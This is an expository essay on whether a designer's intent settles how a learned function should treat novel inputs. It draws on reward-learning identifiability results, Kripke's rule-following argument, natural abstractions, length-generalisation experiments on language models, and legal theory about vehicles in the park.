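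*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which rewards still fit even with unlimited data. If a person always acts optimally, and the learner has seen all the optimal actions in every situation, a set of rewards fits exactly when some number Ψ(*s*) can be assigned to each situation *s* so that the expected reward plus the discounted Ψ of the next situation equals Ψ(*s*) for every optimal action and is less than Ψ(*s*) for every other action.

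This freedom is often harmless. If a robot only has to choose the walker's route in the same town, either reward in the table leads to the same choice. Problems start when the environment changes. Suppose the park is equally likely to be sunny or wet. One candidate reward gives 4 for a sunny park and 0 for a wet one, another gives 1 and 3, and both average 2. If the street is worth 1.5, the park is the better choice under both. In a drier town, where the park is sunny 90% of the time, the averages become 3.6 and 1.2, so the street is now the better choice under the second reward.

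Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the data constrain the learned reward only through such averages, they hardly constrain it at all wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones. The proof requires rewards that can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action. Within one environment, asking people to compare pairs of short behavior sequences reveals more. Under a standard model of how raters make mistakes, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every transition that is possible in training, but give no information about impossible ones, which may be the ones that matter in a new environment.

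The walker may still know exactly which way they would go in the drier town, so their preferences need not be vague. Observing them there would settle the choice between the two candidates.

### Preferences of people who make mistakes

So far the walker has acted optimally, or at least in a way the learner can model, but real people have biases and make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer when it doesn't know how rational a person is. They describe the person by a reward *R* and a planner *p*. The planner represents the person's reasoning, including biases, and turns a reward into a policy π, so that π = *p*(*R*). They assume that the learner already knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation can't help.

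Finding *p* and *R* from π is a bit like finding two numbers from their product, since many pairs fit. The theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. A daily walk through the park could thus come from someone who likes the park and plans well, someone who hates the park and always picks the worst option, or someone who has no preferences and follows a routine.

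An AI system built to help the walker therefore risks doing badly. Whatever it does, some reward consistent with the walker's behavior would put its result at least half as far from the best possible result as the worst possible result is.

The obvious reply is that most of these explanations are silly and the learner should choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Their argument that this doesn't work has four steps:

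1. Applying *p* to *R* gives π, and that operation takes very little code. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself.
2. Some silly pairs take only a few more lines than π. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always outputs π. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
3. A realistic pair needs more information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. A realistic pair must specify how much of each price is bias and how much is liking, and π doesn't contain that division.
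4. If (*p*, *R*) fits, so does (−*p*, −*R*), in which the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. Two minus signs add almost no length, so simplicity can't even distinguish wanting something from wanting its opposite.

Simplicity depends on the programming language used, so the argument assumes a reasonable one. The third step is a conjecture with mostly qualitative support, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If the realistic pair were as simple as the silly ones, they would tie, and we still couldn't use simplicity to pick out the realistic one.

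Physics suggests an objection. The history of the universe results from laws applied to starting conditions, but someone could propose a "law" that ignores the starting conditions and just lists the history. Nobody concludes from this that physics can't find laws. In principle, a physicist could identify the laws by examining how the shortest description of the history works. Perhaps the shortest description of a person's behavior also contains a recognisable reward and planner, but that would be a discovery about how people work, and a simplicity score alone wouldn't reveal it.

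### Hidden preferences or missing ones

The theorem shows only that behavior doesn't determine a reward. It leaves open whether some other fact about the person does, so it doesn't show that people have no definite preferences, though it can seem to. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a blog post by Armstrong, opens with the stronger claim that humans have no values unless we make strong assumptions about their rationality.

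Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which a person's action does not show her intent but her reasoning would. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that she will lose. These opposite motives lead to the same call, so the call alone does not show which one she has, even though her preference is definite. If we could see that her reasoning used the cards and ignored Bob's manner, we would know that she wanted the money.

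The blog post describes a simple machine whose whole program is known. It presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. We could describe the machine as wanting to press the first button and suffering interference, or as wanting to press whichever button the switch selects. There is nothing more to learn about the program that would settle which description is right, and the machine seems to have no definite preference.

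Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies equally to Alice and to the machine, so we can't use it to determine whether a preference that behavior doesn't reveal is hidden or doesn't exist. The theorem covers only what a person does or would do, whereas Quine's test for indeterminacy includes every truth about the person, even those about brain states.

The theorem also covers speech, because answering a question is behavior. Everything the CoinRun designers said and wrote is formally compatible with the hypothesis that they wanted the agent to run right and explained this very badly. We reject this hypothesis because we assume that people who reward an agent for collecting coins usually want it to collect coins. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that people share them without having learned them from observation. Without some such assumption, a label or a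 designer's reply would not be evidence of intent.

Examining a person's brain requires assumptions too. The poker example works only if the parts of Alice's program mean what their names suggest, and brain states have no names. In an online discussion, a reader asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't unless we could also translate a snapshot of the brain into beliefs and preferences.

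Armstrong and Mindermann observe that judgments about what is rational vary between cultures and individuals, and that people's judgments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. They make this observation for another purpose, but it is the best evidence in their paper that some preferences are missing. They infer that any division of behavior into reward and bias contains information about whoever made it. If nothing about the person being judged favors one division over another, the person has no preference on that point. But observers would also disagree if the person had a definite preference and they were all guessing at it from poor evidence.

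## The argument that no past fact fixes how a rule continues

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem leaves open whether some fact beyond behavior determines what a person wants. The philosopher Saul Kripke, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, argued that no such fact exists in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. The argument concerns what people mean by their words, but it applies equally to what they intend. If it is sound, a designer has no definite intent about any input they haven't already dealt with.

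### Plus and quus

Suppose Jones has only ever added numbers below 57. When someone asks her for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus, where *x* quus *y* is the sum of *x* and *y* if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If Jones meant quus, the answer that fits her past meaning is 5.

The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. Hannah Ginsborg, in *Going on as one ought*, explains that Kripke separates this arithmetical sense of "correct" from a second sense, in which an answer is correct if it fits what Jones meant by "plus". The sceptic challenges only Jones's confidence that 125 is correct in the second sense.

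According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic also grants Jones a perfect memory and access to every fact about her mind and behavior that might make her mean one thing rather than another. If she still can't find a fact that makes her mean plus, the sceptic concludes that there isn't one and that her meaning is therefore indeterminate. This test resembles Quine's, which also counts every truth about the person.

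Kripke himself called the quus hypothesis wild, and he called the conclusion that nobody ever means anything "insane and intolerable". Most of the debate since 1982 has been about which step of the argument goes wrong.

### Past answers and instructions

Every answer Jones has given fits both functions, because plus and quus agree below 57. The number 57 is arbitrary, since anyone has done only finitely many sums and there is always a larger one they haven't done.

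The sceptic can make the same argument if Jones says she learned a general method, such as adding the columns from the right and carrying the tens. She has used the word "carry" only finitely many times, so the sceptic can claim that it meant "carry the tens if both numbers are below 57, and otherwise write 5". If Jones explains "carry" with a further instruction, the sceptic can reinterpret that instruction too.

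Some philosophers, including John McDowell, reply that this regress never starts, because understanding a rule doesn't require interpreting it. On this view, the fact that Jones means plus is basic, and we shouldn't expect to explain it by sensations, dispositions or anything else. Kripke thought this reply desperate because it left the basic state mysterious, and he couldn't see how any finite state of mind could rule out a quus-like reading. Defenders answer that he assumed without argument that facts about meaning must reduce to facts of some other kind.

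Even if they are right, a basic intention may not cover every input. The designer's wish to keep cars out of the park could be basic and still include nothing about toys. The philosopher Crispin Wright offers a more specific account, in which a person's own best judgment about what they intend determines what they intend. To apply this account to a novel input, we would have to show that the designer has a best judgment about that input.

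### What someone is disposed to answer

The sceptic can answer the reply that Jones meant plus because she would have answered 125 if anyone had asked. Her dispositions cover many questions that nobody put to her, but not those with numbers so long that she would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers, and her dispositions then fit both functions again.

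The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary objects have unlimited dispositions too. A glass would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before it got there. Similarly, Jones might be disposed to give the sum of two enormous numbers, even though she will never have the chance. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without any change to its physical nature, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add those numbers. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks this gives her the potential to be world champion.

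People are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Smith regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If Smith means by "+" whatever function his answers follow, then 28 is correct for him, and he can never make a systematic mistake.

Jared Warren tries to solve this by counting only answers given in normal conditions, when the speaker is not drunk or exhausted, for example. He also requires the disposition to be stable, meaning that the share of answers other than the sum approaches zero as the number of questions grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who meant a quus-like function could still answer with the sum in all these conditions and be wrong each time. The definition of normal conditions would have to exclude infinitely many such functions without mentioning what the speaker means.

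This objection seems weaker for the designer of a park gate than for a theory of all meaning, because we can assume that the designer's words mean something and ask only what the designer would say about a new vehicle. Someone who relies on idealized dispositions would still have to say which conditions count as ideal and show that the designer would give the same answer in all of them.

### What someone should answer

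Another objection is that dispositions concern only what Jones will answer. If she means plus, she should answer 125, even if tiredness makes her say something else. Kripke concluded that no description of her dispositions could capture what she should answer.

Many philosophers doubt that meaning involves a "should" in any strong sense. They agree that applying "blue" to a ripe tomato is incorrect but deny that this alone creates an obligation. Ginsborg accepts the "should" and builds it into the disposition. In her account, Jones is disposed to answer 125 and also to regard that answer as appropriate, without first grasping a rule that makes it appropriate. Her critics reply that a pattern of answers that seem appropriate still fits more than one function.

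Kripke conceded that no fact about Jones makes it true that she means plus. His own solution was to ask when other people may say that she does. He held that they may if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on simple sums. This practice is useful because it lets us distinguish a grocer who will count out five apples as we would from one who won't.

But a community has also done only finitely many sums, and a sceptic can reinterpret "agree with" like any other phrase. Boghossian and others argue that we can't replace facts about following rules with a rule for when to say that someone follows one.

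Perez Escobar and Sarikaya (2024), in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, use Wittgenstein's ideas about rules to argue that the factors that align people with one another can guide how developers build training datasets. This could work well where people already have a shared practice. For a novel input, a defender of the community view would have to show that the practice covers it. People correct each other about 68 + 57, but they have no practice of correcting each other about what one town's gate should do with a toy car. George Wilson, who reads Kripke differently, holds that what we mean becomes settled only over time. If so, the gate may have to act before there is any answer.

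### Why plus might be the better candidate

The replies so far appeal to something beyond Jones's past answers. The philosopher David Lewis denied that plus and quus are equally good interpretations of those answers. He started from the naive response that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while following quus means doing something different. Since nothing about Jones amounts to an intention to do something different, she means plus.

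To defend this, Lewis needed an objective sense in which all cases of adding are alike. *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis, 1983) argues that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that things that share them really resemble one another. Quus is "worse by a disjunction", because its definition joins two treatments with an "or". *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* explains that he used naturalness as a constraint in addition to fit with use. If several interpretations fit equally well, the one that assigns more natural referents is more eligible.

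Lewis used the same idea to explain laws of nature, and there he used it to answer a problem that Sterkenburg and colleagues raise about machine learning, which is that simplicity depends on the language used. For any theory, however complicated, one can invent a predicate *F* that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true. The theory then becomes "everything is *F*", which is as simple as a theory can be. Lewis rules this out by requiring the basic terms to refer only to perfectly natural properties.

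Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that applies both to physical properties and to mathematical functions, so it isn't clear that naturalness covers arithmetic. Appealing to naturalness also raises a problem about self-knowledge. Jones knows that she means plus without comparing how natural the candidates are, and we usually treat people as authorities on what they mean. If naturalness helped to decide what someone means, a designer could be wrong about their own intent because a more natural rule happened to fit.

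Naturalness counts against the park-gate rule "refuse petrol cars until Friday and admit them afterwards", and probably against most of the patchwork functions that fit the tasted mangoes. It helps much less in choosing between "refuse anything with a motor" and "refuse anything over 100 kg", since neither rule contains a switch like the one in quus. A defender of Lewis would have to show that one of these rules is more natural, and that its naturalness matters more than the designer's reasons for wanting a gate.

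### Natural abstractions

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is related to Lewis's view and can be studied with mathematics and experiments. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* divides the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that, for most systems, the information relevant far away from the system is much smaller than a full description of it. The second is that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries of that information. Wentworth's *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* adds that most human concepts are summaries of this kind. If so, a trained network and its designer would probably both have a concept of a car, and neither would have a concept of a car-until-Friday.

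Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from Quine's point that two models can make the same predictions with quite different internal structures. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of some observations *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains the observations with latents, which are variables the agent doesn't observe directly. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. The answer is that hers must satisfy two conditions:

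- Mediation: once we know the latent, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so the latent accounts for all the information they share.
- Redundancy: we can work out the latent from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets both conditions. For example, temperature is a natural latent when *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated portions of a gas in thermal equilibrium. We can find the temperature from either portion, and once we know it, the details of one portion give no further information about the other.

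The proof assumes that Bob's latent also satisfies mediation. Since Alice can recover her latent from either observation, it consists of information the observations share. Bob's latent contains all such information, so it determines hers. The conditions are also necessary. Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent, so Alice's guarantee can hold only if each alone determines her latent.

This answers Quine's worry well for the concepts it covers, but it gives limited help with novel inputs. A natural latent doesn't always exist. When one does, the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree about the observations, but a network and its designer may disagree about a new kind of input. The version for approximately natural latents also limits only the average uncertainty. If Bob's latent left one of Alice's yes-or-no concepts as uncertain as a coin toss in one case in a million,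 the average would rise by only a millionth of a bit, so translation could fail completely on rare inputs.

Whether minds converge is an empirical question. Wentworth and Lorell mention that babies learn words from a few examples and that neural networks seem to contain many concepts people can recognise. This is some evidence for convergence, although networks that learn from human photographs and text might share our concepts for that reason alone.

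Suppose the hypothesis is true and the gate's network shares all the designer's concepts, including "motor" and "weighs over 100 kg". That would help the network learn the designer's rule for silent electric cars from very few examples. But for the toy car, someone would still have to show that the designer meant one of these concepts rather than the other.

### Why the argument can't single out unfamiliar inputs

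If every reply fails, the argument applies to every input the designer hasn't yet dealt with, including an ordinary bus that arrives at the park tomorrow. The training set contains many buses like it, but the rule "refuse buses until tonight and admit them from tomorrow" fits everything the designer has said or done. If no fact rules this out, *A*(*x*) contains both outputs for tomorrow's bus, just as it does for the toy car. The output for the silent electric car would be unsettled as well.

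The same goes for a new photograph of a cat, or any held-out example in a validation set. Verheggen notes in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* that the problem applies to all linguistic expressions, and it would be surprising if it did not apply to the labels of familiar images. So nobody can use the argument to show that off-distribution inputs in particular lack an intended answer, and anyone who thinks the bus has an intended answer has already rejected the argument.

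If one of the replies succeeds, some facts settle what people mean and intend, but they may still not settle what the designer wanted for the toy car. Someone who thinks they don't needs a reason that applies to toys and not to buses. One such reason could be that the designer wants both safe paths and happy children and has never weighed one against the other.

The premise about finite dispositions comes closest to separating inputs where intent is determinate from inputs where it is not. If a designer's dispositions settle intent wherever the designer has them, and we ignore mistakes, intent might still be indeterminate for inputs too large for the designer to take in, such as a computer program with a billion lines. That would be a real difference between inputs, but it would depend on the designer's capacities, not on the training data. The designer can judge the silent electric car at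 once even though it is absent from the training data, and a training set can contain records too long for anyone to read.

### Addition with longer numbers

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument to language models. A model's training data take the place of Jones's past sums. They argue that good results on a test don't show that the model has learned a rule, since finite examples don't determine one. They expect a model that has learned only patterns in its training data to fail on longer inputs.

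In the main arithmetic experiment, language models were fine-tuned on 50,000 additions and then tested on numbers with more digits than any in training. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.67% | 15.85% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0% |
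| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.12% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with digit columns marked | 20 digits | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |

The last row comes from a version that tells the model which column each digit belongs to but doesn't tell it how to carry.

Stating the rule in the prompt didn't prevent the decline either. Barman and colleagues gave models a step-by-step procedure for addition and asked them to write out each step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right but only 39% of 35-digit ones, and Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 0%. Of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums, only 24 came with a correct sequence of steps.

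Another test used 214 pairs of word problems. In one problem, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write the general formula, here (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*, and then use it on a problem with the same structure but different numbers. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored 91.6% and 90.2% when solving the new problems directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% when applying their own formulas. With the most extreme numbers tested, the scores for applying formulas fell to 43.5% and 30.4%.

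These results are useful for understanding how models fail, although none of the models was among the most capable of 2026. They don't support Kripke's argument, and the argument doesn't really predict them. A model that got every sum right up to a million digits would be just as open to a quus-like interpretation. The argument applies equally to Qwen3-0.6B with and without marked columns, yet marking the columns raised accuracy on the longest numbers from 0% to 34.20%. The differences come from how the models represent numbers and how they were trained, as Barman and colleagues partly acknowledge when they attribute most of the improvement to an inductive bias from the marked columns.

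The experiments test whether a model learned the intended function, as CoinRun did with the coin, and the intent itself is not in doubt. Barman and colleagues chose arithmetic because the correct continuation is "independently specified", and they could mark an answer wrong only because they knew that "+" meant plus. If the sceptic were right about everyone, their answer key would be as indeterminate as the model's rule.

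### Fixing a continuation by symmetry

Owen Lewis, Ghani and colleagues (2025), in *Filter Equivariant Functions*, also begin with quus, but they ask which functions have only one possible continuation. Suppose a function turns the list [2, 3] into [3, 2]. It might reverse every list, so that [2, 4, 3] becomes [3, 4, 2]. Or it might behave like quus, reversing short lists and leaving [2, 4, 3] as it is. Two symmetry conditions rule out the second possibility:

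- Filter equivariance: deleting all elements of a certain kind and then applying the function gives the same result as applying the function and then deleting them.
- Map equivariance: replacing elements according to a fixed scheme, such as adding 1 to each, also gives the same result before or after.

If we delete the 4 from [2, 4, 3], we get [2, 3], which the function turns into [3, 2]. So 3 must come before 2 in the full output. By map equivariance, the function also turns [2, 4] into [4, 2] and [4, 3] into [3, 4]. So 4 must come before 2 and 3 before 4, which makes the full output [3, 4, 2].

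A single example is enough here because the conditions are strict. Among functions that output each element exactly once, only reversal and leaving the list unchanged satisfy both. Sorting satisfies the filter condition but not the map condition, since replacing elements can change their relative order. For functions like sorting, Lewis and colleagues prove that the outputs for all sublists with two distinct values determine the output for the whole list, and give an algorithm for combining those outputs.

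The symmetry is itself an assumption about the function, and it can be wrong. Consider a function that repeats the first element once, the second twice and the third three times, so that [3, 7, 5] becomes [3, 7, 7, 5, 5, 5]. This rule is sensible, but it isn't filter equivariant, because deleting the 3 before applying the rule moves the other elements forward and changes how often they appear. A system that could learn only filter-equivariant functions would fail a designer who wanted this one. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptic could challenge the symmetries too, and they don't claim to answer Kripke.

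Nobody doubts what "reverse" should do to three numbers, so the theorem is about how a function extends once we know it has the symmetry. It can help with intent only if we also know that the designer wants the symmetry. At the park gate, wanting to treat toy cars and toy tractors alike is a modest constraint of this kind, but the designer is still undecided about both.

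## Cases the designer never settled

Kripke's sceptic treats tomorrow's bus and the toy car alike. On a narrower argument, the designer's intent does cover the bus, and words and aims fail to settle only some of the cases nobody has thought about. In the middle of the twentieth century, Friedrich Waismann developed this argument for words, and Hart developed it for rules and the aims behind them.

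### Words without a settled application

In 1945, Waismann imagined someone checking that there is a cat next door by stroking the animal and hearing it purr. Later the animal grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. We could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, and Waismann thought that nothing in our use of "cat" determines which is right. He called this possibility open texture. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define this exactly in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, where a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor any other fact determines whether the word applies.

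This definition is about missing facts, but Waismann often wrote about missing foresight. In a passage quoted in Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart*, Waismann argues that we can't completely foresee the conditions in which we will use a word. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises him for not properly separating meaning from knowledge. The criticism matters because people can fail to foresee a case that their words already cover. For example, the word "bus" covers purple buses even when used by someone who has never imagined one.

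Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but we can fix that by agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. "Gold" is precise in practice but has open texture. Chemists might one day find a substance that passes every test for gold and gives off a new kind of radiation, and we might not know whether to call it gold. We can't write rules for such doubts in advance because we don't know where the next one will come from.

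Shapiro and Roberts trace some of these cases to assumptions that fail. In an example they take from the philosopher Simon Blackburn, people could once assume that the woman who produced an egg also carried the child, and usually that she raised it too. Medical technology separated these roles, and the old use of "mother" didn't determine which woman was the real mother. The coin and the right-hand wall in *CoinRun* were separated in a similar way, but the game's designers had cared about the coin all along.

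Many philosophers make an exception for words like "gold", which they take to refer to whatever underlying kind science discovers. That exception doesn't apply to "vehicle", since people make and classify vehicles for their own purposes.

A word's open texture, meaning that its application to some cases is unsettled, isn't enough to show that the intent behind it is indeterminate. A council might put up a sign banning vehicles, which leaves it unclear whether roller skates are banned, even though every councillor wanted to keep skaters out. To show that intent is indeterminate, we need an argument about what people want as well as what their words mean.

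### An aim that stops short

Hart gives such an argument in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*. He starts with two fathers teaching their sons how to behave in church. One says that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering. The other takes off his own hat and tells his son to watch. The boy who learns from the example doesn't know whether he must use the same hand, move just as slowly or put the hat under his seat. Hart points out that the boy can be in doubt even about things his father has clearly thought about. In those cases the father has a definite intent, but the example doesn't reveal it.

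A rule stated in words removes much of this doubt, but Hart says that rule-makers have two further handicaps. They don't know every combination of circumstances the future may bring, and as a result they have a "relative indeterminacy of aim". If the world had only a finite number of features and we knew all the ways they could combine, we could decide every case beforehand. As things are, we make rules with a few clear cases in mind.

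A rule against vehicles in the park clearly covers cars, buses and motorcycles. By excluding them, the lawmakers have chosen peace and quiet over whatever people would gain by driving there. An electric toy car raises the separate question of whether to give up some of that peace for the children who enjoy such toys. Hart says the lawmakers haven't settled this question because they didn't anticipate it. When a toy car turns up, they can weigh the competing interests and make the choice they find most satisfactory. Their choice makes the original aim more determinate and also settles what "vehicle" means in this rule.

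The argument depends on three premises:

1. A designer's aim is only as definite as the choices the designer has made between competing interests.
2. The designer of the gate has made no choice between a peaceful park and the pleasure of children in toy cars.
3. Nothing else, such as the purpose of the rule, takes the place of that choice.

If all three are true, no fact settles what the designer wanted for the toy car. The same isn't true of the bus, because the designer chose to keep buses out.

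Hart also explains why some aims cover unfamiliar cases better than others. Few circumstances change how we judge killing a person, so a legislature can simply forbid it and list a few exceptions, such as self-defence. Taking reasonable care is different because the burden of a precaution varies. Stopping to look and listen before crossing traffic is hardly a burden, unless the driver is taking someone who is bleeding to death to hospital. So a designer who wants the gate never to close on a person has almost certainly settled the case of a person on stilts, even if the training data contain nobody on stilts.

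### Foreseeing a case and settling it

Hart moves too quickly from "we didn't anticipate it" to "we didn't settle it", because a designer can settle a case without anticipating it. The gate's designer may never have thought about silent electric cars either. But an electric car sets the driver's convenience against the safety of walkers, just as a petrol car does, and the designer has already chosen between those. The toy car raises a conflict that the designer never faced.

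People can also foresee a case and leave it open. The legal scholar Solum (2010), in *The Interpretation-Construction Distinction*, describes drafters who can't agree on some point and deliberately choose ambiguous wording so that someone else has to decide later. A designer could likewise leave open how to treat a kind of vehicle that drives past the park every day.

The first premise has a problem too, because a choice needn't be conscious. Hart himself notes that chess players often move correctly without thinking about the rules, and that we can tell they are following the rules partly because they would cite them if challenged. Similarly, the designer may have already ranked children's pleasure above quiet without putting it into words. If the designer had campaigned for a noisy playground in the same park and dismissed the neighbours' complaints, that would be good evidence of a ranking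 that also covers toy cars.

So Hart's premises need a broad notion of choice that includes settled attitudes as well as decisions. This makes it harder to show that the designer has made no choice, since we would have to rule out attitudes that never came up. It is harder still if the intent includes answers the designer would have given if asked. But the premise remains plausible, because people often discover when a new conflict comes up that they don't know what they want, and their other attitudes don't always favor one answer.

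### Whether purpose fills the gap

In 1958, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied to an earlier version of Hart's example. He imagined patriots who want to mount a fully working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Fuller thought we can never tell whether a rule applies without asking what it is for.

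The truck is a strong example against reading intent directly from a rule's words. It has a motor and weighs well over 100 kg, so both rules that remained after the silent electric car would ban it. But if the designer banned vehicles only to keep the park quiet and safe, a truck that never leaves its pedestal does no harm, so the designer's purpose settles the case and both rules give the wrong answer.

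Schauer prefers another of Fuller's examples, because someone might deny that a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle. A railway station forbids sleeping in order to stop homeless people from living there. A passenger whose train is late nods off on a bench. The passenger is certainly asleep, but isn't the kind of person the rule was aimed at.

Hart later conceded that a legal system could use a rule's purpose or intent, instead of its wording, to separate clear cases from unclear ones. He could still deny that purpose settles whether the toy car is allowed, since his point was that the purpose itself is incomplete. If the designer wanted quiet above everything else, the gate should keep out the toy car, but it should also keep out walkers who talk. The designer lets walkers in, so the wish for quiet must have limits, and nobody has worked out what those limits are for toys.

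Fuller could appeal to a broader purpose. According to Schauer, Fuller thought the purpose of law as a whole was the reasonable regulation of human conduct. But Schauer also points out that the purpose a reasonable person would see in a law can be very different from what its drafters had in mind. Even if the broader purpose led to a sensible decision about toy cars, it wouldn't show that the designer had already made that decision.

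### Whether there is always a right answer

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that judges can draw on more than the purpose of a single rule. One of his main examples is *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case of 1889. Elmer Palmer killed his grandfather, who had named him in his will. The statute on wills made exceptions for fraud, duress and incapacity but not for murder. The court ruled against Palmer, although, as Schauer notes, the majority and the dissent agreed that he would inherit under the statute's plain wording.

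Dworkin held that the judges had found the law rather than invented it. He thought a judge should look for principles that fit the existing statutes and decisions and give them the best moral justification. In a developed legal system, he argued, this method nearly always leads to one right answer, even when good lawyers disagree. If the same were true of the park gate, the question about the toy car would have an answer that nobody had worked out yet.

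Dworkin thought his method would rarely produce ties because a modern legal system contains so many statutes and decisions. But the gate's designer may have left only a memo and some labelled examples, and several rankings of quiet against play could fit those equally well.

Another, more basic difference is that Dworkin was asking what the law requires, and he didn't think that depended on what lawmakers had in mind. The intended function depends only on what the designer wants, so someone can agree with Dworkin that the law has a right answer about toy cars and still hold that the designer's intent has none. The exception is a designer who defers to the best justification of the town's laws, as another might defer to an insurer's list.

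### Whether the answer exists but nobody can know it

Epistemicists make the most general challenge, which is that vague words have exact boundaries that we can't know. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, the view's best-known defender, would say that there is an exact height, to a fraction of a millimetre, at which a man becomes tall.

One argument for this comes from logic. Suppose the sentence "Carl is tall" is neither true nor false. Since it isn't true, Carl isn't tall. Since it isn't false, it isn't the case that Carl isn't tall. These two conclusions contradict each other, so the sentence must be true or false. Critics usually reject the step from "the sentence isn't true" to "Carl isn't tall", but that means giving up a very natural principle about truth.

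Williamson also argues that we can't find the boundary because it depends on how a whole community uses the word, and a tiny change in use would move it slightly without our noticing. Someone who guessed the exact height would be right only by luck, so they wouldn't know where the boundary is.

If this applied to everything a designer wants, *A*(*x*) would never contain more than one output unless the designer accepted several. Every case of indeterminate intent would then be a case of unidentified intent that no evidence could resolve.

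Solum rejects a similar view in law, which he attributes to the legal scholars John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport. On this view, a vague expression always has a meaning with a sharp cut-off. Solum's counterexample is a host who asks a friend not to invite any tall men to a party. He says the request, as people ordinarily use "tall", contains no cut-off such as six feet. This is a weak reply to Williamson, who agrees that ordinary speakers know of no cut-off and claims to explain why.

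A better reply is to accept that, as a matter of logic, the designer either wants the gate to refuse toy cars or lacks that wish. But a designer who lacks that wish need not want the gate to admit toy cars. Someone who has never heard of a play has no wish to see it and no wish to avoid it. An undecided designer can likewise lack both wishes about toy cars, and we don't need a hidden boundary to explain this.

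Epistemicism is harder to dismiss when the designer's wish is itself vague. Suppose the designer wants to keep "heavy" vehicles out but has no particular weight in mind. An epistemicist would say there is an exact weight at which the gate should start refusing vehicles, and others would deny this. Half-formed wishes, which are borderline cases of wanting something, raise the same problem. Whether such intent is unidentified or indeterminate depends on an unresolved dispute about vagueness. The dispute makes little practical difference to a developer, because even an epistemicist doesn't expect anyone, including the designer, to find the cut-off.

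### Finding a meaning and giving it effect

A court has to decide the case in front of it even if the lawmakers never settled the point. Many legal scholars divide this work into interpretation and construction. Solum defines interpretation as discovering the linguistic meaning of a legal text, and construction as giving the text legal effect.

For example, the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech. The text doesn't mention billboards, but American courts have developed rules about expression on them. Those rules are part of the amendment's legal effect, not part of what its words mean. Solum treats linguistic meaning as a fact about how people use words. But defending a construction requires reasons about what the law should be or how judges should behave.

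Interpretation usually resolves ambiguity, since context shows whether "cool" describes a chilly room or Miles Davis. When a text is vague, interpretation can only show that it is vague, and a court that needs a line has to draw one by construction. Solum calls the area where the text leaves such lines undrawn the "construction zone".

He also considers "irreducible ambiguity", which interpretation can't resolve. It may arise because too little evidence about the context survives, or because the drafters were ambiguous on purpose, so that no fact makes one sense the correct one. Solum gives both situations the same name because a court needs construction either way, but the meaning is unidentified in the first and indeterminate in the second.

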